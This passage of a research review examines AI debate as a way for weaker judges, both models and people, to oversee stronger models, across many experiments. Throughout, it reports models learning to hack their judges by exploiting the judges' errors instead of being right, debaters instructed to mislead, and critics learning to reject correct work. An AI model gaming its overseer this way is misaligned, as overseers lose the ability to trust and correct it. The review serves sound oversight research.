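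Some results were much worse. Debate left the judge below 50% in seven of the 12 combinations of judge, benchmark and pair of debaters. The lowest figures were 32.6% and 34.7%, both for GPT-4o-mini on Humanity's Last Exam. Each is about three standard errors below 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When the questions were rebalanced so that each debater was right about half the time, judges fell below 50% in nine of the 12 combinations, with a low of 24.2%.

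This conflicts with an assumption in the mathematical model that Jiang and colleagues use. The model assumes that a judge of zero ability chooses correctly between the debaters' two answers half the time, and that this probability never falls as ability increases, so a weak judge can never do worse than guessing. The results suggest that weak judges can do worse, although another possible explanation is that they often chose an answer that neither debater had defended, which the model assumes is rare.

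One possible explanation is that the judge often finds the wrong answer appealing from the start. On a hard question, a weak judge and a stronger model may make the same mistake, and the dishonest debater then only has to defend what the judge already believes. A judge that knew nothing about the subject might do better, because it would have no mistaken belief to reinforce. If this is common, a formula that gives weak judges a 50% floor would overestimate their accuracy on the hardest questions.

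The researchers also compared judges of different strength by adding GPT-4 as a judge and keeping the same pair of debaters. They ranked the three judges on each benchmark by unaided accuracy. For the weakest judges, disagreement resolution was on average 6.3 percentage points more accurate than debate. For the two stronger tiers, debate was more accurate by 3.7 and 2.8 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from a conflict between experts, while weaker ones find it easier to check an agreement.

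The direction of the result is plausible, but the ranking of judges by ability is rough. On one benchmark, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B scored only 1.6 points apart unaided, a difference of two questions out of 126. The comparison also covers only one pair of debaters, because the judges hardly differed in ability on the other pair's questions.

The collaborative protocol mainly protects weak judges by giving them less to decide. Let T be the probability that the two models agree on the right answer and U the probability that they still disagree at the end. Ignoring rare exceptions, the judge's accuracy is roughly

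T + U × q

The models agreed in at least 96% of cases on every benchmark, so U was at most 4%, and raising q from 50% to 100% would add at most 2 percentage points. When the models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time, so it caught almost none of the cases where they agreed on a wrong answer. The protocol works well with a weak judge only if the stronger models are honestly looking for the truth, which Jiang and colleagues assume.

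### A minimum level for judging

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) used debate to rank models, and its results also bear on what weak judges can do. The debates covered 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. One debater defended the official answer and the other proposed an alternative, then they swapped roles. The judge did not know which answer was official. Four debaters played the full set of matches under each of seven judges.

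Six of the judges ranked the debaters in the same order, from Mistral Large at the top to Mistral 7B at the bottom. The table shows how many of their 300 debates these two won under each judge.

| Judge | Wins for Mistral Large | Wins for Mistral 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 209 | 93 | 116 |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 68 | 147 |
| GPT-4o mini | 233 | 61 | 172 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 202 | 81 | 121 |
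| Llama 3.1 8B | 167 | 127 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the test questions | 169 | 117 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 150 | 149 | 1 |

Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, could not separate stronger debaters from weaker ones. This apparent threshold arose because the judge kept failing to give its verdict in the required format, and the software then awarded the win to the defender of the official answer. Each debater defended that answer in 150 of its 300 debates and won almost exactly that many. The result shows that a judge must be able to follow instructions, but not how well Mistral 7B understood the arguments.

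The other judges all ranked the debaters correctly, but both versions of Llama 3.1 8B separated them by much smaller margins than the stronger judges did, so judging ability seems to weaken before it disappears. Training the model on the test questions raised its own accuracy on them from 50% to 82%, but apparently did little to help it tell a strong debater from a weak one.

The agreement between judges doesn't establish that weaker models could reliably evaluate superintelligent ones, although Cao and Zhao take it as evidence that they could. A judge could rank debaters correctly by rewarding fluent and confident arguments, without knowing which answers were true. Oversight requires the judge to find the right answer in each case, which the win counts don't measure.

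Kenton and colleagues found that judges rarely gave invalid responses in the 2024 experiments, so formatting problems don't explain why Gemma 7B failed to benefit from debate. They don't explain the result for Qwen3-4B either, since it returned usable verdicts but its critic was hardly better than the judge itself. A weak judge can fail because it doesn't follow the instructions, can't follow the argument, or receives arguments no better than its own judgment. A single capability threshold is unlikely to account for all three.

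## Judges held fixed while debaters are trained against them

Most debaters in the experiments so far had fixed abilities. If a model is instead trained to win debates while its judge stays fixed, the capability gap widens as the model improves. The model also gets thousands of attempts to convince the same judge, so it can learn which errors that judge makes. A judge that is reliable on ordinary answers may therefore do much worse on answers from a model trained to convince it.

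Judge hacking means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. The worry goes back to work on reward-model overoptimisation by Gao and colleagues. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recounts, they found that the gap between a learned reward and the true one grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Earlier experiments with self-play training on hidden texts measured whether the judge became more accurate. The experiments below mostly measure whether the trained model's own answers improve, since developers would use those answers.

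### Training with and without a critic

In their 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The trained model soon exceeded that rate. In one version, the model proposed a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In another, the same model also acted as a critic and wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge decided. A longer version let the proposer reply to the critic.

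The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer earned the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic earned the remaining share, apart from penalties for bad formatting or excessive length. These rewards did not depend on the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they also ran a version that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Judge's correlation with the truth |
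|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | fell steadily |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | stayed stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | no judge |

Without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

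The estimate that debate recovers 45% of the performance gap is rough, because the answer-key result comes from a single run. Using the lower end of that result's 95% interval, 75.9%, as the ceiling would raise the share to about 66%. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

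The critic may not account for all of the stability. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer, so slower learning could explain part of the delay in judge hacking.

Without a critic, the judge's verdicts kept getting worse even as the gap in mathematical ability between the trained model and the judge narrowed. At the model's peak, its accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher than the judge's, and that lead shrank as its accuracy fell. Meanwhile, the model kept getting better at convincing this particular judge.

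That skill seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded by the answer key did much better on its training problems than on held-out ones. The difference was much smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. Their explanation is that a judge may make the same exploitable error on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question.

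### How hacking weakens the reward for being right

A simple model shows how judge hacking can reinforce itself. Let p be the share of problems that the proposer solves, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The proposer's average reward is

R = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a debater earns a reward of 1 each time the judge accepts its answer. It solves 70% of problems, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Solving 5 more problems in every 100 would raise its average reward by 0.03, as would getting the judge to accept 10 more of every 100 wrong answers. If the judge already accepted 80% of wrong answers, solving 5 more problems in every 100 would raise the average reward by only 0.005.

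The reward for becoming more accurate depends on a − b, so each successful hack reduces the incentive to learn maths. A critic can help by keeping a − b from shrinking, even if the judge still makes many mistakes.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues expected a judge that couldn't solve the problems itself to benefit more from a longer debate. They tested this with the weakened judge, which had to answer briefly without reasoning first. The table shows how the judge's correlation with the truth changed during training.

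| | No critic | Critic | Critic and rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard judge | steady decline | stable for much longer | no further benefit in preliminary runs |
| Weakened judge | fastest decline | slower decline | slowest decline |

With the weakened judge, the proposer's accuracy followed the same order, highest with a rebuttal and lowest without a critic. With a rebuttal, the proposer was almost as accurate under the weakened judge as it was under the standard judge with a critic but no rebuttal. By this measure, one extra turn made up for most of the lost judging ability.

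Even with the extra turn, the judge's correlation with the truth started lower than the standard judge's and fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer from this that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a lower level does slow learning.

The reward formula suggests why this could be true. A judge whose a − b stays at 0.3 will keep rewarding accuracy, while one whose a − b falls from 0.6 to zero will stop. Because training averages over a huge number of verdicts, it can still work when the judge makes many random errors, but it works poorly when the proposer has learned to cause the errors.

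The evidence comes from only one judge model in two settings. Weakening the judge both lowered its absolute capability and widened the gap between it and the debaters, so the experiment can't show which change caused the faster hacking.

The extra turn didn't make the debaters honest either. With the weakened judge, the critic often made false claims and the proposer's replies became more aggressive. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, which the researchers treat as tentative evidence that the extra turn helps.

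The researchers also instructed the debaters to mislead the judge. A proposer told to give a wrong but convincing answer started with much lower accuracy, but training raised it to about the usual peak. With the weakened judge, this happened even when the critic was also told to mislead, although the judge's verdicts were worse. Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a relatively mild test and leave models that have learned to mislead for future work.

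### When the critic hacks the judge

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. If the judge rejects nearly everything, the proposer gets almost no reward for being right. Kenton and colleagues kept the game balanced by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalising longer ones. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. However, the limit may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

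The critic's main difficulty was convincing the judge rather than recognising errors. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using true labels and solutions from a fixed model. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

Elasky and colleagues found a large gap between critic and judge in the pairings that benefited from debate, but a large gap may not be enough. The judge's verdicts could be too inconsistent to give the critic a clear training signal, or the judge could fail to change its verdict in response to good arguments. Either way, a better judge might help even though the gap is already large.

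Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent training experiment on an easier set of maths problems. Its debaters used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and its weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. Debate training made the proposer more accurate than training without a critic did, but less accurate than training on the answer key did. The critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps.

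The reward formula allows the proposer to improve even as its judge gets worse, as happened here. Suppose the judge's acceptance rate falls from 90% to 30% for right answers (a) and from 30% to 5% for wrong ones (b). The judge now rejects most right answers, but a right answer still earns an average of 0.25 more than a wrong one. The proposer keeps learning from that difference until the critic eliminates it.

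Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome partly to saturation. In the other experiment, the starting model could already solve most of the problems and recognise correct solutions, so there was little left for either debater to learn. They suspect this is why that experiment's researchers limited each response to 768 tokens, which artificially weakened the proposer. Saturation could also encourage false criticism, because a critic rewarded only when the judge rejects a solution has few real errors to find if most solutions are correct.

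The debate rules also differed. The critic had the last word in both versions of the debate in the concurrent experiment, while the proposer had it in the rebuttal version by Kenton and colleagues. A limit of 768 tokens also leaves far more room for persuasive attacks than one of 150 words.

The concurrent experiment also tested a stronger judge, the same Qwen3 model as the debaters. The critic still learned to hack this equally capable judge, but more slowly and less severely. The stronger judge also removed most of debate's advantage, because it classified almost every solution correctly at the start and all the training methods reached similar accuracy. These results come from a single random seed, so the ordering of the methods is uncertain.

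### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

Training both debaters together makes it hard to tell which one's improvement matters. The research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to strengthen each separately. For every question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results.

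If N solutions have ranks from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest, drawing n of them with replacement and keeping the best selects the solution of rank k with probability

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, each has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1. When n is 10, the highest-scoring solution has an 18% chance. Critiques are selected the same way, except that the process favours those that leave the proposer with the lowest scores. The proposer's selection then favours solutions that do well against those critiques.

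The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a Qwen3.6 model as the judge. On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. This is judge hacking, and it occurred without any training. Adding a critic prevented it, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further.

The benefit depended on the task. On abstract grid puzzles, selection alone, without a critic, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On formal proofs, a rebuttal made the proposer less accurate, and letting the proposer reason for longer worked better than adding a debate. The same debaters can therefore hack a weak judge more easily on some tasks than on others.

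Strengthening the critic from a single prompted critique to the best of ten made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. This appears to conflict with preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, where training with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer.

The two results may be compatible. A trained proposer can learn a strategy that defeats the same critic every time, which best-of-N can't do because it chooses separately on each question. An unchanging critic could therefore be useful at first and lose its value as training continues.

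Arcadia Alignment also treats its finding about the critic as inconclusive. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the effects varied by question. On five of the ten programming problems, a more strongly selected critic improved accuracy, apparently because it was more likely to find an input on which the program failed. On one problem where even the best critiques contained no such input, stronger selection made the results worse.

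### Letting the judge adapt

A 2026 experiment with image classifiers varied the debaters' strength more finely and let the judge learn. The judge saw only 4 of the 36 squares in an image and had to say what the image showed. In the version without an opponent, one agent named a class, such as the digit 7, and chose all four squares. In the debate, an opponent chose two of the four squares to make the named class look less likely. At full strength, each agent found its best possible choice against the judge. The researchers weakened the agents by making them pick at random from a larger set of good options.

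The first judge was trained only on random squares and then held fixed. It was much more robust to stronger debaters when they opposed each other. Without an opponent, the agent named the right class less often as it became stronger, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. With an opponent, accuracy at full strength ranged from 4 points lower to 2 points higher than with random choices.

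However, the opponent added little information. The debate was never more than 3 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random squares. It mainly stopped the agent from finding the rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge.

The researchers then retrained the judge on the squares the agents chose. The table shows how often the agent named the right class at full strength against a fixed judge and against a retrained one.

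| Images | Fixed judge, no opponent | Fixed judge, debate | Retrained judge, no opponent | Retrained judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Clothing (altered to remove simple cues) | 51% | 73% | 75% | 75% |

Debate's advantage disappeared when the judge was retrained. The comparison isn't exact, because the retrained judge was also told which class the agent had named, and the agents searched fewer combinations against it. Even so, part of debate's benefit in experiments with a fixed judge may come from protecting a judge that isn't retrained on its mistakes.

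That doesn't mean retraining can replace debate. The image judge learned from true labels, which are missing on the tasks where developers most need help with oversight. The agents also supplied only squares of an image, with no arguments, so they couldn't give the judge the kind of reasoning that a weak judge lacks on hard maths problems.

### The judge's level or the gap

Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as a problem that gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. This could mean that hacking depends on the gap, or that weak judges are easy to hack whatever model they supervise. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared these explanations by varying the judge and the trained model separately. Wang used no critics and trained models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems against fixed judges that didn't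 see the right answers.

Wang measured hacking by how much the judge's acceptance of wrong answers increased. If F0 is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and F is the share it accepts later, the measure is

h = (F − F0)/(1 − F0)

The measure is 0% if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before, and 100% if it accepts all of them. The table shows the average for steps 101 to 150 of training, using the four judges that supervised both models.

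| Judge | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 41% |

Using a different trained model with the same judge (across a row) changed the result by at most 16 percentage points. Replacing the smallest Qwen judge with the largest (down a column) lowered it by 55 to 60 points. This pattern is close to absolute dependence.

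Wang also chose pairs of judge-model combinations in advance to test the effect of the gap directly. One pair compared the smaller model under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the larger model under the 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge's lead over the trained model was greater in the first combination, so hacking should have been slower there if only the gap mattered. Instead, h reached 50% after about 26 steps in the first combination, compared with 90 in the second. The other pair also contradicted the prediction.

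A weaker model may have more to gain from hacking, which would work against the effect of the capability gap. In the reward formula, the benefit of getting the judge to accept more wrong answers is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the share of problems the model solves. The smaller model initially solved 33% of the problems and the larger one 61%, so the smaller model potentially had more to gain from fooling the judge.

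Wang tested only 12 combinations, too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap statistically. More importantly, the judge was at least as large as the trained model in all but one of them, and in that one there was hardly any gap, since the judge solved 58.5% of the problems and the trained model 61%. The experiment shows that a poor judge can fail even with a large lead over the trained model, but it can't show what happens when the trained model is far ahead.

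Size was also an unreliable guide to a judge's resistance across model families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, averaged 37%, 67% and 85% when supervising the smaller model. Larger judges did better within each family, but a developer choosing between families would need to test the judges while debaters are trained against them.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained models to write stories, using judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. For a writer with 4 billion parameters, judges that answered without written reasoning kept producing better results as their size increased beyond the writer's. This is evidence against the idea that increasing a judge's size stops helping once it matches the size of the model being trained.

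However, accuracy before training was a poor way to choose a judge. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but judges that answered directly produced higher-rated writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. This fits Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that a judge's decline during training may matter more than its starting level. A larger model, not people, rated the writers. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

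*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for reasoning judges. Models trained against non-reasoning judges soon earned higher rewards from those judges but lower scores from a much larger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, while models trained against reasoning judges earned high scores from both their own judges and the reference judge. The reasoning judges had learned by imitating the reference judge's reasoning, which Liu, Yu and colleagues found essential. The judges that Raychev and colleagues used learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without such examples.

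Those high scores were misleading because the 8-billion-parameter model had learned a strategy that fooled both its own 4-billion-parameter judge and the 120-billion-parameter reference judge. The smaller judge may have picked up some of the reference judge's weaknesses by imitating it. But the strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in training, so making the judge more capable overall than the debater is not enough to prevent judge hacking.

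## People as judges of stronger AI debaters

Small language models are convenient judges for experiments, but developers need oversight that works with human judges, whose weaknesses may differ. Khan and colleagues found that people were more accurate than model judges in every format when only the debaters could read the story. More recently, people have also gained from debates that made small models less accurate. This is hard to explain if the capability gap alone determines whether debate helps.

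### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten topics that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. The human judges were online workers who had agreed not to look anything up. The researchers kept 507 human judgments across five conditions, so each result is based on far fewer.

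Each person first said whether they believed a general claim, for example that humans have built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements, read the debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, so they randomly dropped some responses when one group was too large.

The table shows the results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

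| Format | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

After a debate, people corrected 35% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 11% of their right ones, so they must have learned something about the truth from the arguments. After a consultancy, they changed right and wrong answers about equally often. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after debate.

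The 16-point gain from debate is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. The group started below 50% because the false statements matched some people's mistaken general beliefs, and only 20% of those people began with the right specific answer. Random guessing would have raised the whole group's accuracy to 50%. With 92 people, the final accuracy of 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above that.

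People in two other conditions also judged a debate alone before joining a group discussion, so their individual judgments can be added to the data. Across all three conditions, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is smaller, but the final accuracy is now about three standard errors above chance.

Combining several people's verdicts helped a little more. In 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time. This is close to the 62.8% expected from three people who are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent errors. Letting people discuss the debate made them more confident but no more accurate.

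### The same debates with eight model judges

Carro and colleagues had eight language models judge the same debates. They consider the capability gap to Opus 4.5 largest for people and the three small open models, and smallest for the five proprietary models. The table shows accuracy when the models were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points | Statistically significant |
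|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | no |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | no |

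People gained from debate while the small models did badly, though both judged debaters much more capable than themselves. This is evidence against both the idea that a large gap makes debate fail and the idea that it helps by giving the judge more to learn.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best at a medium capability gap, with Sonnet 4 too close to the debaters and the small models too far from them. They call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. But people presumably had the largest gap, and they gained. GPT-5.2 also gained, though it is newer and generally stronger than Sonnet 4 and so was probably even closer to the debaters. The evidence for GPT-5.2's gain (p = 0.044) is only slightly stronger than the evidence for Sonnet 4's loss (p = 0.068).

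Part of the puzzle comes from comparing changes in accuracy instead of final accuracy. After the debates, people were right slightly under 60% of the time and the small models between 48% and 63%. Their final accuracy was similar, but the models had started with far more knowledge of the answers. This difference also makes it hard to rank people and models on one scale of ability. People were the weakest judges in terms of what they knew at the start, but a person may still be better than a 4-billion-parameter model at following an argument.

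The small models also strongly preferred whichever argument they read first. Llama was right in 83% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order in a similar comparison. A judge with this bias would probably do badly whoever was debating, which suggests that the small models' poor results reflect their own limited ability more than the capability gap between them and Opus 4.5. Testing this would require repeating the debates with weaker debaters.

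### Prior beliefs and other complications

People and models started at different accuracies, which makes the comparison between them less reliable. A judge that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points, while one that starts at 41% can gain up to 59. Carro and colleagues also instructed the models to hold either a right or a wrong general belief, to make them more comparable with people.

The table shows what happened to judges with wrong beliefs.

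| Judge with a wrong general belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

People seem much easier to correct than most of the models, but the models were only instructed to hold a belief, which is a poor substitute for actually holding it. GPT-5.2 got 85% of the questions right without the instruction, so it hardly needed a debate to learn the answers. The instruction told models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept giving wrong answers may have put more weight on keeping the assigned view than on revising it.

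The questions have problems too. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, using reliable sources for the true ones, but no experts checked their work. One general claim they counted as true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which an expert could reasonably dispute. The questions also test factual knowledge, so they reveal little about whether people can follow a long chain of reasoning.

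The debate rules may also have made lying harder, because each debater had to keep its arguments consistent with the general claim it was defending. In a debate about US aviation policy in the 1970s, the dishonest debater therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed while its opponent described Concorde. It might have been more convincing if it could have admitted that Concorde flew and misled the judge only about the policy.

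### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true. In each of the 448 debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts, citing sources the researchers had given them, and the judge could question them between rounds. The study also included 448 consultancies.

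| Judge's prior views | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped people with mainstream views most, with accuracy 15.2 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. About half of that difference arose because consultancy made their answers less accurate. Compared with their own first answers, people with and without mainstream views both gained about 7 points from debate, so prior views made almost no difference to how much debate helped.

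A single dishonest consultant was far more dangerous than a debate. When people began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they ended with the right answer in only 49% of sessions, or 40% for people with mainstream views. The same people also judged debates, where an opponent could answer each debater's arguments.

When the experiment was repeated with model judges, GPT-4o was right after debate 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B 70.7%, almost the same as people. GPT-4o was judging copies of itself, so the only capability gap came from the debaters' access to sources. Qwen was much less capable than the debaters but was not visibly less accurate than GPT-4o. If each model judged about 448 debates, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for GPT-4o.

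Changing the judge's instructions affected its accuracy more than changing its size. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on their human participants, including their views on COVID-19, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. A persona does not add to a model's general ability, so two judges with the same ability can differ by 8 or 9 points in accuracy.

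Both teams used Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o as judges, but their questions differed and only one team gave its debaters sources, so the differences between their results don't show the effect of stronger debaters. Qwen was right 70.7% of the time with GPT-4o debating and 58.6% with the stronger Opus 4.5, as expected if a wider capability gap makes judges less accurate. With the same change in debaters, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 69.8% to 84.9%.

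### Differences in ability between people

No published experiment seems to have measured how people's general ability affects their accuracy as judges of AI debates, or compared experts with non-experts on the same debates. Such a study would have to be large. If people are right about 60% of the time, detecting a difference in accuracy of 5 percentage points between the more and less able halves would take about 1,500 independent verdicts from each half (with 80% power at the 5% significance level), and detecting a 10-point difference would take about 380 from each.

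The closest evidence is *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which studied people who knew that a model was usually right. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, first alone and then after talking to a model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on exactly three of the four. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model's help, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

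Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, which is similar to a one-round debate without replies. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no clear overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, which is when oversight is most needed.

Participants then took four reasoning tests. Accuracy on the main task correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and even more weakly with syllogistic reasoning (0.15). It did not correlate significantly with the other two tests, including the Cognitive Reflection Test 2, which measures whether people resist an intuitive but wrong answer. Numeracy did not predict the main outcomes once the researchers accounted for other factors, such as the topic.

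These results don't show that ability is unimportant. Each person answered only four questions, so luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. If people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, even a perfect measure of it would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with their scores, so the observed correlation of 0.25 could reflect a fairly strong relationship. But more numerate people may have known more answers to begin with, which would raise their scores without making them better at judging the model's claims.

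Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people helped by a model had done better than either people or the model alone. They found that on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the earlier success may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This helps only when judges know things the model doesn't, so the benefit should shrink as models improve.

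In an older experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate headlines or trivia statements before and after advice from GPT-3. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and people who did well on a three-question test of cognitive reflection were again not necessarily less affected. People did find explanations less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons given. But they had only one adviser, so nobody pointed out such errors to them, as an opponent in a debate could.

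### Chess players with stronger advisers

Chess has an established measure of skill, so it suits experiments that vary the judge while holding the adviser fixed. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to assess 20 positions by choosing one of four evaluations. The players could revise their answers after seeing an adviser's. For half the positions, the adviser was a master rated 2335, who was right 75% of the time. The rated participants averaged 1490, and by the Elo formula a player with that rating would score less than 1% of the points against the master.

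| Players | Before advice | After the master's advice | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated half | 41.8% | 50.8% | 9.0 |
| Lower-rated half | 31.2% | 42.5% | 11.3 |

The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. The better players stayed ahead after the advice, but both groups would have done much better by copying the master's answers. Even when they knew who he was, players who disagreed with him kept their own answer about half the time, so people can evidently trust a stronger adviser too little as well as too much.

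This is the cleanest comparison of skill among people, but it differs from debate because the adviser was honest and gave only an evaluation, without reasons. Better players might have gained more if they could have checked his analysis.

A forum user called Zane tried something closer to debate in *Deception Chess* (2023). A weaker player faced a computer with help from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. Zane organised only two games. In the first, the player and his advisers had ratings between roughly 800 and 1600. The player won, but he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had focused on whether each suggested move looked good, which he found easier than coming up with moves himself.

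The games were a weak test of deception because the liars gave mostly good advice early on to gain trust, and the computer played so badly that they had little time to exploit that trust. One liar made up a threat to the player's queen to talk him out of a strong-looking move, and learned afterwards that the threat was real.

In the second game, a newcomer to chess lost with three advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com, one honest and two lying. He was short of time and followed one of the liars into a decisive blunder that the honest adviser had warned against. After the game he said he was sure that this adviser had been lying, but he hadn't realised that there were two liars. The wider skill gap may have contributed to his loss, since the advisers could hardly discuss more than a move or two ahead with him. He was also confused about chess notation, and one game at each level isn't enough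 to separate these causes.

A related forum post, *AI debate* (2023), presented a written debate about which of two chess moves to play. Three readers answered, one with a US rating of 2100 and the others with Chess.com ratings of 1900 and about 1450, and all three chose the weaker move. The post's author, who wrote both sides of the debate, was a weaker player than the 2100-rated reader and later admitted that the two moves were too close in strength for a good test. The lowest-rated reader first leaned towards the better move, but rejected it because the analysis in its favour was too long to check.

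## Whether a stronger judge still matters when debaters are far ahead

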